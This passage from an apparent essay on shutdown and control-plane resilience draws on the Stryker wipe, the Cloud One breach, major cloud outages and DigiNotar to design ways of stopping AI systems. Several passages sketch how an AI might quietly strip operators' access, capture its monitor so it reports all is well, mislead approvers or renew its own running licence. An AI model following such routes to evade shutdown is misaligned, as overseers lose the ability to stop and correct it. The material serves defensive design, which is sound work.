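In a filing on the day of the attack, Stryker told investors of a "global disruption to the Company's Microsoft environment". The company sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland, its largest hub outside the United States. An unnamed employee told the *Irish Examiner* that people with Microsoft Outlook on their personal phones had lost the data on those phones. If so, the console could erase devices that Stryker did not own, and some employees may not have realised they had agreed to this when they set up their work email.

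Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) report disruption to order processing, manufacturing and shipping. Electronic ordering was offline, so hospitals had to order manually through sales representatives. Some procedures planned for the week of March 16 were rescheduled because shipments of patient-specific implants were delayed. On the first day, a healthcare professional at a large American university medical system told Krebs on Security that they could not order their usual surgical supplies, though the American Hospital Association did not yet know of any direct effect on hospitals.

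Stryker's products already in hospitals kept working. Its defibrillators and connected beds operated independently of its corporate network. Some of its hospital communication and monitoring services ran in Amazon's and Google's clouds, outside the Microsoft systems that the intruders controlled. SurgiCount, Stryker's system for counting surgical sponges, could run without Wi-Fi for up to 30 days, though with fewer functions.

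This is good evidence for dividing control. Somebody with full control of the console that managed Stryker's office computers could not switch off a defibrillator in an ambulance, because no command from that console could reach it. The separation was not quite complete, since one of the cloud services, Vocera Ease, used Microsoft's identity service for logins. Stryker said the attack had not affected that component, but a break-in can spread through a shared login service.

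Recovery took far longer than the attack. On March 23, Stryker said its teams had acted quickly to "regain access" and remove the intruders, which suggests that it had lost at least some control of its own systems. It also corrected its statement from the first days that there was no sign of malware. Investigators had since found that the intruders used a malicious file to run commands that hid their activity. The file could not spread to other machines. It matters mainly because an owner trying to take back a control plane needs to know what the intruder is doing.

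Two weeks after the attack, most staff in Cork were still not back at their sites, and employees were learning to set up internal systems from scratch, according to Cork Independent's *Stryker staff largely still at home*. The newspaper also mentions reports that Stryker itself wiped whatever the intruders had left, as a precaution. If that is right, Stryker decided, as OpenAI did with its research cluster, that rebuilding was safer than trusting what remained. By March 31, after three hours of wipes had caused nearly three weeks of disruption, Stryker had restored electronic ordering and most manufacturing sites, according to TechCentral.ie's *Stryker restores most manufacturing after cyberattack* (2026).

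Stryker (2026) reported first-quarter sales of $6.0 billion, up 2.6% from a year earlier, and an 8.5% fall in adjusted earnings per share. Sales had grown by 10% to nearly 12% in every quarter of 2025, according to Healthcare Dive. The chief executive told investors that the attack had "meaningfully" affected growth, but Stryker did not give a total for the effect. At the 2025 growth rates, sales would have been roughly $430 million to $550 million higher. This estimate is crude, and much of that revenue may only have been delayed, because the chief executive expected the distortions to even out over the year.

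### Approval by a second administrator

Microsoft and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, both recommended a small quorum afterwards. On March 14, Microsoft (2026) advised organisations to give administrators only the permissions their jobs require, make their logins harder to steal, and require a second administrator to approve sensitive changes. On March 18, CISA (2026) urged organisations to follow this advice and gave device wiping as an example of an action that should need a second account's approval.

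The approval feature for remote wipes already existed at the time of the attack. Sawyer's post had announced it ten months earlier, in May 2025. Stryker did not say in its updates whether it had turned the feature on.

Under the procedure in Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, one administrator requests a wipe and gives a reason. A second, who must belong to a designated group, approves or rejects the request. If the second approves it, the first then confirms the wipe. No administrator, however senior, can approve their own request. A request expires if nobody acts on it for three days.

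This turns a one-of-n system into something close to a two-of-n quorum. In the earlier illustration with five keyholders, moving from one approval to two made a forced stop about ten times less likely, while a blocked stop remained very unlikely. That makes the change well worthwhile for a company where any one administrator can erase every laptop.

A second approval protects well against a single stolen login, a single malicious insider or an administrator who selects the wrong group of devices. It offers less protection against an intruder with two accounts, because Intune cannot detect whether one person controls both. Stryker's intruders had reportedly taken over one administrator account and created another with the highest level of rights. The new account would still have needed to belong to the approver group to approve a wipe. But this protection holds only if changes to roles and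 groups also need a second approval, which is presumably why Microsoft advises companies to start by requiring it for role management as well as wipes.

The second administrator also has to read the request carefully. The requester writes the justification, and an approver who sees twenty routine requests a day may stop reading them. An AI system that could write a convincing justification, or had already misled the first administrator, might get both approvals without stealing anything. The two administrators may also work on laptops managed by the same console, which would make them less independent than they appear.

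Microsoft's software counts the approvals, so a flaw in the console could let someone bypass the count. Forged logins, like those intruders made in 2023 with a stolen Microsoft signing key, might also allow this.

Requiring approval can also delay urgent wipes. Microsoft notes that Intune sends no notification when a request arrives, so an administrator who needs to erase a stolen laptop at night has to wake a colleague to approve it. If a company also requires approval for role changes, defenders may need two people to remove an intruder's rights through the console. That rule can also lock administrators out by blocking the role changes they need to make the approval system work. Microsoft's remedy is to remove the rule, fix the roles and then restore the rule, so the power to remove rules should have at least as much protection as the power to wipe.

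A better rule might separate reversible actions from destructive ones. One administrator could lock a lost phone immediately, but erasing it would take two. For an AI system, any one responder could pause a model, but several would have to agree before anyone deleted its weights. This would keep the emergency stop quick without giving everyone with a login the power to cause permanent loss.

Two other parts of Microsoft's advice limit the damage from a compromised administrator. A company can restrict each administrator to a particular region or business unit, which brings the central console a little closer to distributed control. If no account at Stryker had been able to command more than a tenth of the devices, one stolen login would have put about 8,000 of them at risk instead of 80,000. A company can also grant high-level rights only for a limited time, like a running licence for the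 administrator. A stolen login may then be of little use if its rights have already expired. Neither measure helps much if some account can still lift the restrictions for everyone.

Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* argues that CISA's steps harden administrative access but do not fully address the wider architecture, and that companies should protect device management as strictly as the systems that control identity. Stryker's experience supports this. A console that can erase nearly every computer in a company is as dangerous in the wrong hands as the login system, even if it is normally used to install apps.

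### Taking back a console from an intruder

Owners also need a way to remove an intruder who is already inside. Code Spaces stored software developers' source code on Amazon's cloud. According to the notice it posted afterwards, an intruder got into its cloud control panel in June 2014 and demanded money. Staff tried to regain control by changing the passwords, but the intruder had already created spare logins and, on seeing the attempt, began deleting the company's data. Within about 12 hours most of the data and backups were gone, and Code Spaces closed down.

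The intruder could watch the defenders because both were using the same console. Code Spaces had kept backups, including some it described as offsite, but the intruder deleted much of this data as well. A backup protects against a hostile administrator only if that administrator's credentials don't allow them to erase it.

An AI system trying to stay running might behave differently, since deleting everything could destroy what it depends on. It would have more reason to remove its operators' access quietly. An operator who revoked the AI's credentials one at a time through a console it can read would have the same problem as Code Spaces, because the first revocation would warn it of the rest. Cutting its network or power from outside the console would avoid that warning.

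### Cloud One and the cost of distrust

The Air Force started Cloud One in 2017 to bring its computing onto one platform, using resources from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. One of the platform's applications collates air-defence radar data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. In 2023 Cloud One's leaders publicly claimed a "100% success rate" against attempts to break in.

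On November 27, 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, in an article The Straits Times also ran as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026). Two sources said the intrusion was discovered within the previous month or so, during a system upgrade. One source said the intruders had reached the control plane, and compared it to a universal remote. In theory, they could have used it to check whether aircraft were operational or where spare parts were going, but it was unclear whether they had.

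A day later, an Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), gave a much milder account. Its anonymous source called the breach a minor nuisance that had affected no mission-critical or classified systems. The source also said the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had mitigated the threat, although an investigation involving the White House's National Security Council was still under way.

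| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Hackers got into Cloud One | Three anonymous sources in The Straits Times, one in ABC News |
| They reached the control plane | One anonymous source in The Straits Times |
| They got in during early 2026 | One anonymous source in ABC News |
| They affected no critical or classified systems | One anonymous source in ABC News |
| They stole data | Not established |
| Who they were | Not established |

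Both accounts can be true. Intruders might have reached the control plane and done little with it, or reached a part that governed only less important applications. If the dates in both accounts are right, the intruders got in many months before anyone noticed. The Air Force has declined to comment on the status of its systems. On December 3, *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) still called the breach "reported".

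The Air Force responded by pausing the migration of back-office applications to Cloud One, according to three of Reuters' sources. It also blocked updates to applications already running there, and a fifth source said some users had lost their administrator rights.

Each of these steps makes sense if an intruder may be in the control plane. Moving more applications onto the platform would put them within the intruder's reach. An intruder who could alter updates might use them to get into applications that were still clean. If any administrator account might be compromised, revoking rights is quicker than finding out which accounts are.

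But the same steps also hindered repairs. The Straits Times reports that Air Force staff could not install fixes just as the technology industry was disclosing a new batch of serious software flaws. Known flaws therefore stayed unpatched on a platform that had just been breached. Blocking updates for a few days is probably less risky than allowing them, but the risk grows the longer the block lasts, and public reports do not establish how long it lasted. Revoking honest administrators' access also leaves fewer people who can repair or stop the system, and if Cloud One used a quorum, those administrators would count as absent.

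Spreading work across four cloud companies would have given little protection against the intruders if one control plane directs all of it. It is unclear from the reports how much of the platform the intruders could have controlled.

An owner can make it less disruptive to stop trusting a management console by preparing a separate route for urgent repairs, with its own credentials and machines that nobody uses for ordinary work. Microsoft's advice on Intune includes a related measure, a documented emergency path with a review of every change made through it. The separate route must be guarded, because an intruder who found it could avoid the approvals on the normal one. It also needs regular testing, or the owner may not learn that it has stopped working until they no longer trust any other route.

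## The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

An owner can also lose a control plane without an intruder. On June 12, 2025, a policy record with blank fields disabled the part of Google Cloud that checks customers' requests, in every region at almost the same time. Engineers applied a worldwide fix within 40 minutes. Both the fault and the fix spread quickly because Google manages these checks centrally.

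### How one record spread

Customers' programs use Google Cloud by sending requests to its APIs, the interfaces through which one program gives instructions to another. Google first checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota, a limit on how much of a service they may use. The main program in this checking system is called Service Control.

Each region has its own copy of Service Control and its own database of policies, so the design looks distributed. But quotas apply worldwide, and Google copied policy changes to every region's database almost instantly. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from one of Google's customers, reprints Google's full incident report, which gives these steps:

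1. On May 29, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time to catch any fault early. None appeared, because the faulty part of the code would run only after a certain kind of policy change.
2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change of that kind entered the databases with some fields blank.
3. Within seconds, the change reached every region.
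4. Each region's copy of Service Control read the blank fields. The new code could not handle them, so the program crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Google had released the code in stages but had not done the same with the data that the code would read. An off switch can have a similar weakness. If engineers install a stop command everywhere but never run it, they may discover its faults only in an emergency.

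Physical faults are often easier to contain. In August 2026, maintenance on fibre cables reduced network capacity in Google's us-west1 region, and automatic rerouting failed. According to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026), both the control plane and the data plane were disrupted for two hours and 22 minutes, but workloads in other regions were unaffected.

Blank values are dangerous in any control plane that can remove things. In February 2026, a clean-up job at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, read an empty value as an instruction to remove every internet address range that customers had brought to its network. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the job withdrew about 1,100 ranges, roughly a quarter of the total, before engineers intervened, and that the outage lasted six hours. A safer program would treat a blank as an error and change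 nothing.

While Service Control was down, Google's services rejected many requests. The affected products included Gmail, the web console, the service that manages permissions, and the Vertex Gemini API, through which customers use Google's AI models (Google, 2025). However, virtual machines and other rented infrastructure already in use kept running.

The same fault could therefore cause both kinds of shutdown failure. Customers who relied on the Gemini API might have lost access to a model they wanted to keep using, while customers running their own model on a rented virtual machine might have been unable to stop it through the console. There is no public evidence that anyone urgently needed to stop a model that morning, but nothing in the design would have prevented such a need from arising during the outage.

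### Forty minutes to a worldwide fix

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They then prepared what Google calls a "red button", a switch that programmers had built with the new feature two weeks earlier. It turned off the part of Service Control that was reading the faulty policy. The switch was ready about 25 minutes after the outage began, and engineers had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes. The smaller regions began to recover first.

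This speed is the main advantage of central control. Every region ran the same program, so one diagnosis and one fix worked for all of them. If each region had run different software maintained by its own team, the blank record might have crashed fewer regions, but each affected team would have had to find and fix its own fault.

In July 2026, OpenAI needed more than five hours after an alert to stop its first run. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because a program that crashes worldwide is obviously broken, whereas OpenAI's staff had to decide whether their agents were misbehaving. But Google also benefited from building a narrow switch in advance. Whenever an AI company gives a model a new tool, it could likewise build a switch that disables that tool for every copy of the model at once.

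The red button restored service by removing a check. This is probably reasonable for a quota, since it does little harm if a few customers exceed their limits for an hour. Google also plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that it still serves requests when one of its checks breaks. It is unclear whether this will cover permissions as well as quotas. If a quota limits how many machines an AI agent can rent, failing open gives the agent a reason to break the check. Permission checks that constrain such an agent should fail closed, even though this will cause some outages.

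Google's other main remedy is to send policy data out gradually, with time to notice errors. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, asks in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) what new problems this might create, including a future outage caused by regions holding different data. Gradual rollout could also slow an emergency response. If the order to revoke a stolen credential took an hour to reach the last region, an intruder could keep using the credential there for an hour. Google may need a faster route for revocations than for ordinary changes. That route would need strict limits on what can be sent through it, because a faulty order could again stop services everywhere.

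### Why a large region took longest

In us-central1, one of Google's larger regions, recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. The red button had fixed the original fault there too, but many copies of Service Control then restarted at the same time and overloaded the database they all read from.

Programmers usually prevent this kind of overload with randomised exponential backoff. Each program waits for a random time before trying again, and the range of possible waits grows after every failure. Suppose 1,000 copies restart in the same second and the database can serve 100 requests a second. Without backoff, most requests fail and the copies immediately send them again, which keeps the database overloaded. If the copies spread their attempts over a minute, the database receives about 17 requests a second, well below its limit. Service Control did not use backoff, so engineers had to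 slow the restarts themselves and send some of the traffic to other databases.

Google's preliminary summary gives slightly longer times, with the outage starting at 10:49, every region except us-central1 recovered by 12:48, and the outage ending at 13:49, three hours after it began. By either account, the last region took far longer to recover than engineers took to fix the fault. An AI service stopped worldwide would probably have a similar problem when restarted, which could make operators more reluctant to stop it.

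Google also took about an hour to post its first public notice, because its status page had failed in the same outage. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, so they lost it along with the services it monitored.

### Facebook and circular dependencies

A circular dependency exists when repairing one component requires a second component that works only if the first one does. Facebook's outage on October 4, 2021 is an example. According to Facebook (2021), an engineer doing routine maintenance ran a command meant to measure spare network capacity, and it disconnected all the company's data centres from one another. A bug kept Facebook's tool for blocking dangerous commands from stopping it.

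A safety rule then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites run DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. If one of these sites cannot reach the data centres, it stops advertising its DNS servers to the rest of the internet. This is sensible when one site has a fault, but the whole network was down, so every site stopped advertising at once. Nobody could find Facebook's servers, even though they still worked.

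The outage disabled both the network that engineers used to reach the equipment and the DNS that many of their repair tools needed. Their out-of-band access, a separate connection meant for such emergencies, also failed. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down and the equipment was deliberately hard to modify even with physical access. The outage lasted almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons facebook went down so badly last week*.

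Facebook considers slower recovery from a rare outage an acceptable tradeoff for better everyday security. That is reasonable for a social network. But if an AI system might capture its own control plane, the last resort may be people physically cutting the power, and the time they need to get through the doors adds to the shutdown time. Facebook had at least practised large restarts. It brought services back gradually because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes.

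Operators can look for circular dependencies by listing what they need for a shutdown, such as a login, a network connection and a way to reach colleagues, and checking whether each would still work if the AI system controlled the cluster. If the login service runs on that cluster, they need another way to get access.

The staff's own communications also belong on the list. Kerravala (2026) reports in *Six days, six outages* that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 simultaneously disrupted Outlook, Teams, the security product Defender and the device-management console Intune for nearly 24 hours in 74 countries and territories. Safeguards meant to contain regional problems had failed. A company that used Teams to call its responders and Intune to lock stolen laptops could have been unable to do either. Haranas names OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected, though it is unclear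 whether the outage affected anything they would need to stop a model.

### Amazon's automation could not repair itself

Amazon's outage of October 19 and 20, 2025 began in software it had designed to keep its cloud available. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the system that maintains DNS records for DynamoDB, a database many other Amazon services use. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate locations, and each can apply the Planner's lists on its own.

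One Enactor was running unusually late with an old list. Another had applied the newest list and begun deleting outdated ones. The late Enactor then wrote its old list over the new one, and the clean-up deleted that old list because it was far out of date. This left DynamoDB's main address in the region empty and the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them by hand.

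The three Enactors provided redundancy but were not a quorum, since any one of them could change the record alone. If each change had required two of them to agree, an Enactor that had seen the newer list could have refused the older one, but every routine update would have taken longer.

The delayed Enactor had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but only once, before it started. That check was out of date by the time it wrote the list. Human approvals can also become outdated. If two managers approve restarting a model at noon and a serious alert arrives at one o'clock, a restart at two should need a new approval.

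A smaller failure in the same outage is perhaps more worrying for AI oversight. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. During the outage the system returned invalid data instead, so the bypass did not start and the site locked out legitimate users. An AI system that took over its monitor would have good reason to keep the monitor reporting that all was well, and a safeguard triggered only by a lack of response would not detect this.

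| | Google, June 2025 | Facebook, October 2021 | Amazon, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find the cause | 10 minutes | Not published | 50 minutes |
| Time to fix the original fault | 40 minutes | Not published | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| Length of the outage | Up to 3 hours | Almost 6 hours | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| Method of repair | A switch built in advance | Engineers on site | Manual repair of DNS records |

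### Static stability keeps work running, wanted or not

Virtual machines already running on Amazon's cloud stayed healthy throughout the outage, as Amazon's rule of static stability requires. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* explains that each physical server keeps a local copy of the information it needs to route network traffic. If the control plane fails, the server keeps using that copy.

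The rule costs money because the system must have spare capacity ready before anything fails. A service that needs 100 machines and runs in three separate zones would keep 50 in each, 150 in total, so that any two zones can carry the full load. The extra machines are worth the money for most customers, such as a hospital whose booking system should not go down because Amazon temporarily can't launch new machines.

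But a server that has lost contact with its control plane cannot distinguish a bug from an attack, so an AI system that disabled the control plane would get the same protection as the hospital's booking system. AWS also notes that a server may miss updates such as deletions and new security rules while the control plane is impaired. If an operator tried to isolate a model with a new firewall rule, the rule might never reach the machine.

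Amazon's outage involved a type of lease that resembles a running licence but has the opposite effect when it expires. A management system holds a lease on each physical server and must renew it with a check every few minutes. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired. The virtual machines kept running, but their owners lost some control over them because the management system could not process changes to their state, including shutdowns and reboots, until it had a new lease.

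For about an hour and a half, customers also had trouble logging in to Amazon's management console, including some using it in other regions. An owner might still have been able to end a program from inside its virtual machine, but only with a login that did not depend on the failed services.

An outage at Microsoft's Azure cloud on February 2, 2026, affected the stop command more directly. A mistaken configuration change blocked access to files that Azure needed to manage virtual machines. IsDown's *Virtual Machine service management issues* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's notice, which lists "start" and "stop" among the operations returning errors. Microsoft's later *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2026) puts the total duration at 12 hours and two minutes. Microsoft's monitoring detected failures in some regions after 26 minutes, but it took another 77 minutes to connect the problems across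 regions. An owner who needed to stop a machine during the outage might have had to find another way.

A shutdown can also be delayed without failing completely. During a Google outage in May 2025, operations that create, change or delete virtual machines took minutes instead of seconds, and the slowest took hours, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025).

### What a running licence costs

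A running licence has the opposite weakness, because harmless outages stop the system too.

Amazon's data-analysis service, Redshift, shows how serious this drawback can be. The machines in a Redshift cluster hold credentials that expire unless refreshed. When some expired during the outage, Redshift's automation tried to replace the machines, but Amazon could not launch replacements, so those clusters became unavailable. Operators restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than 25 hours after Amazon had repaired the DNS records. Customers' ordinary virtual machines kept running throughout.

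Restarting is also difficult. When DynamoDB recovered, Amazon's management system tried to renew its leases on a very large number of servers at once. The work took so long that leases timed out before it finished, which created more work. Engineers had no established procedure for this and needed about three hours to restore all the leases. A service that licensed thousands of AI systems could get stuck in the same way after an outage, unless it staggered the renewals.

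The length of these outages gives a rough idea of how long a licence would need to last. Suppose an AI system renews its licence every hour, and an outage begins just before a renewal is due. The licence is already an hour old, so it must last an hour longer than the outage. It would need to last about four hours to survive an outage like Google's, almost seven for one like Facebook's, and about 13 for one like Azure's.

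By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against the simulated network Zero Energy took just over five hours. A four-hour licence would have expired before that run finished if the owner had stopped renewing it at the start, but a licence long enough to outlast Facebook's outage would not have. Even with the four-hour licence, the margin is only about an hour, so somebody has to notice the trouble early. If a program renews the licence without checking anything, the licence protects only against a broken connection.

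An owner could also survive outages without lengthening the licence by having three renewal services, run by different companies on different clouds, and requiring approvals from any two. The system could then keep running if one service went down, and an AI system that captured one service still could not renew its own licence. With two services, either able to renew the licence alone, the owner would also survive an outage, but the AI system would have two targets and need to capture only one. The two-of-three arrangement would still fail if all three services relied on the same DNS provider or login system.

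Static stability is clearly the better default for ordinary websites. But for an AI agent that can run code and hold administrator credentials, a few unnecessary stops a year are probably acceptable, as long as people do not depend on the agent for something urgent.

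## Trust shared between organisations: DigiNotar and the stolen Microsoft key

If either of two services can renew an AI system's licence, the system has to capture only one of them to keep running. Web browsers similarly rely on hundreds of companies as roots of trust. For years, any one of these companies could vouch for any website, and the website's owner might never find out. In the summer of 2011, somebody used a false certificate from DigiNotar, a small Dutch company, to impersonate Google to roughly 300,000 internet users, nearly all of them in Iran.

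### What a certificate authority signs

When somebody opens google.com, encryption stops others on the network from reading the traffic, but it does not show who is at the other end. To identify itself, Google's server presents a certificate, a short file signed by a company called a certificate authority, stating that a particular public key belongs to google.com. The browser checks the signature, and the server proves that it holds the matching private key. An impostor with a false certificate for google.com passes the same checks. If the impostor can also redirect a user's traffic, they can collect the user's password while the browser shows a secure connection.

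Each browser relies on a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires any authority joining or staying on Chrome's list to follow common rules agreed by authorities and browser makers, pass a full audit every year and report its failures publicly. Google can drop an authority that breaks the common rules, but no single organisation, Google included, can grant exceptions to them.

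Browsers have good reasons to accept many authorities. A single worldwide authority could charge what it liked, a fault there could affect every secure website, and few governments would want to rely solely on a foreign company to identify their sites. The Dutch government had its own class of certificates, PKIoverheid, which DigiNotar and other companies issued. *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), an article by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, reports that hundreds of companies worldwide were in the certificate business.

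Browsers generally accepted a signature from any authority on their list for any site, even one that was not the authority's customer. Google could not protect itself by choosing a careful authority, because an attacker could still use a careless one to get a certificate for Google's sites.

Suppose a browser trusts 300 certificate authorities, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of a breach that lets an intruder issue certificates. The chance of at least one such breach in a year is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. Every site shares that risk, however secure its own authority is. Real authorities vary in security, and an intruder who can look for the weakest will probably succeed more often than this estimate suggests.

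### 531 false certificates

DigiNotar started in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of an investigation by the security firm Fox-IT, dates the break-in to June 17, 2011. The intruder reached the servers that issued certificates on July 1 and produced the first false certificate on July 10. The investigators identified 531 false certificates. These impersonated sites including Google, Facebook, Skype and Microsoft, according to *DigiNotar (2011)*, a case summary by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre.

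There may have been more. The servers stored their own logs, and the intruder, who had full administrator rights, deleted or altered some of the records. Suspicious entries were therefore evidence of misuse, but their absence did not rule it out. OpenAI had a similar problem with its research cluster in 2026.

An attacker who controlled the servers still needed an active signing key to issue a certificate. The keys were held in a separate device, and somebody had to activate each one with a smartcard. DigiNotar appears to have left some keys active, because the logs record its servers automatically signing routine lists of revoked certificates. The card for certificates used in retail payments had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout, and the Dutch cabinet later said those certificates were still reliable. Keeping a card in a vault is a good safeguard, but it is inconvenient if the key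 has to sign something every few hours. The owner of a key that renews AI licences would have the same reason to leave the card in.

DigiNotar discovered false certificates on July 19, after repairing an automatic test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. Staff revoked them, along with others they found over the following days. By the end of July they believed they had contained the incident, but they had missed a certificate that worked for every Google address.

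The way browsers checked for revocation made this omission worse. A browser could ask DigiNotar's server whether a certificate was still valid, and the server followed standard practice by answering "good" for any serial number it did not recognise. Revocation worked as a stop order, and DigiNotar could not give that order for a certificate it did not know about. Between July 30 and August 29, its server approved the false Google certificate more than 650,000 times.

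On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the default so that its server approved only certificates on a list of known valid ones, which effectively revoked every unknown certificate at once. A similar rule for AI models, allowing a cluster to run only copies on an approved list, would have stopped the checkpoint that OpenAI took ten days to find.

### A warning in Chrome

Large-scale interception began on August 4. Hoogstraaten and colleagues report that by the time it ended, DigiNotar's server had received requests from 298,140 internet addresses to check the Google certificate. About 95% of the addresses were in Iran, and most of the others that the investigators sampled were relays that people use to hide their location. The count only roughly indicates the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some older browsers never sent these requests. Whoever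 intercepted a Gmail login could read the victim's stored mail and use it to reset passwords on other services.

On August 28, a Gmail user posted on a Google support forum that Chrome had blocked the site. The false certificate satisfied the rules that all browsers shared, but it failed an extra check in Chrome. For Google's own sites, Chrome also compared certificates with information that Google had built into the browser, a technique called certificate pinning.

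The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on August 29. That was 50 days after the intruder issued it and 41 days after DigiNotar first found false certificates. The cabinet told parliament that the company had never informed the state of the break-in.

Pinning protected people who used Chrome to visit Google, but customers of a Dutch bank would probably have seen no warning if an impostor had used a false certificate for the bank. Even in Chrome, more than three weeks passed between the start of the mass interception and the first known report. Perhaps most people who see a browser warning close the page and try again later.

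### The cost of withdrawing trust

Revoking the false Google certificate was not enough, because nobody could list the other false ones. On September 2, Fox-IT reported that the intruder had also reached the server that issued government certificates. That night the Dutch interior minister announced that the government no longer trusted DigiNotar and had taken over its certificate operations, with the agreement of the company's American owner.

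The Dutch government took over DigiNotar just after calling it untrustworthy. *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie), explains that the government wanted to keep browser makers from rejecting every Dutch state certificate, whichever company had issued it. The government also needed someone to revoke DigiNotar's certificates in an orderly way while customers moved to other suppliers.

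Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), the cabinet's letter of September 5 to the lower house of parliament, put the number of DigiNotar certificates in the tens of thousands. The cabinet was especially worried about automated links between computers, because a program that rejects a certificate may just stop sending data, whereas a person who sees a warning can telephone the tax office. The government could not easily predict what would break. Dirkx (2012), in *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a report by the government's audit service, found that before the crisis the government did not know how many of DigiNotar's PKIoverheid certificates each public body held or what they used them for.

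Microsoft was preparing an update that would make Windows reject all of DigiNotar's certificates. Dutch officials feared that the update might interrupt ordinary payments, and the cabinet asked for more time. Microsoft released it to the rest of the world on September 6 and to the Netherlands on September 13, according to a second letter to the Tweede Kamer (2011). The extra week gave Dutch organisations time to replace their certificates, but it also left Dutch Windows users exposed for longer to any false certificates that nobody had found.

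Hundreds of authorities could issue certificates, but a few software companies decided which authorities to trust. Their lists of trusted authorities were in effect a central control plane for the whole federation. Microsoft could make Windows reject certificates from a national government's supplier with one update, and the government could only ask it to wait. This power finally stopped the misuse of DigiNotar's name. It could also cut off thousands of legitimate websites if a company used it by mistake or an intruder captured the update system.

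The disruption was modest. Online public service counters failed in a few municipalities, and the introduction of on-board computers in taxis was delayed by about six months, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable. The tax authority planned to be lenient with people who filed late because of the incident. Land registry officials, notaries and bailiffs needed special measures to keep exchanging data after September 28, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer. A court had already declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20.

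Computable reports that the state claimed €8.7 million from the bankrupt company, but the bankruptcy trustee said there was no money to pay it. The trustee also argued that the telecoms regulator had withdrawn DigiNotar's registration too hastily and without enough regard for its customers. But it is hard to see how the regulator could have kept vouching for DigiNotar after an intruder had controlled all eight of the servers that issued its certificates.

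Some of this good outcome was luck. Dirkx points out that the worst news arrived on a Friday, which gave officials a weekend to work before offices opened. Supervision had done little to prevent the crisis. DigiNotar's last audit report dated from March 2011, three months before the break-in. The public oversight bodies relied heavily on the auditor's opinion, and auditors never made surprise visits.

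But the Dutch government also benefited from having several suppliers, because organisations could buy replacement certificates from companies the intruder had not reached. The cabinet later planned to install certificates from more than one issuer in the same system, so that a future switch would be quicker.

### Certificate Transparency

Pinning worked because Google had a record to compare with the false certificate. Certificate Transparency gives every website owner something similar, by making authorities' certificates public. Google's *Certificate Transparency* explains that site operators can then check for certificates they never requested, while browser makers can check whether an authority follows its own stated practices. For an ordinary website the process works like this:

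1. The site's owner asks an authority for a certificate. The authority prepares a nearly finished version, called a precertificate, and submits it to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt with the time, which is a promise to add the certificate.
3. The authority puts the receipts into the final certificate and signs it.
4. When somebody visits the site, the browser rejects the certificate unless it comes with enough valid receipts.
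5. The owner, or a monitoring service working for the owner, searches the logs for the site's name and looks for certificates that the owner did not order.
6. If one turns up, the owner asks the authority to revoke it and can warn the browser makers.

The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but cannot quietly remove or change them. They rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data. The log hashes every certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains for the entire log. Altering an old certificate would change that final hash. When the log grows, anyone who saved the earlier final hash can use a short proof to check that all the old entries are still there. Twenty hashes are enough to prove that a log of about a million certificates contains a particular one, because each round of pairing halves the number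 of hashes and 2^20 is just over a million.

A dishonest log operator could still sign a receipt and never publish the certificate. Partly for this reason, Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from logs run by at least two operators. A certificate that lasts up to 180 days needs receipts from two logs, and a longer-lasting one needs three. The three-log rule now matters less because new certificates have been limited to 200 days since March 15, 2026 (DeBlasio, 2026, *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*).

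Until 2022, one of the receipts had to come from a log that Google ran. O'Brien (2022) announced in *Chrome CT Policy Update* that Google was dropping that rule for certificates issued from April 15 of that year. In *Chrome removes One Google Log requirement from CT policy*, Hardenize welcomed the end of a single point of failure "at least in theory", but thought the system needed more log operators to be resilient in practice. If nearly everyone uses the same two operators, a fault at either one can delay new certificates for much of the web.

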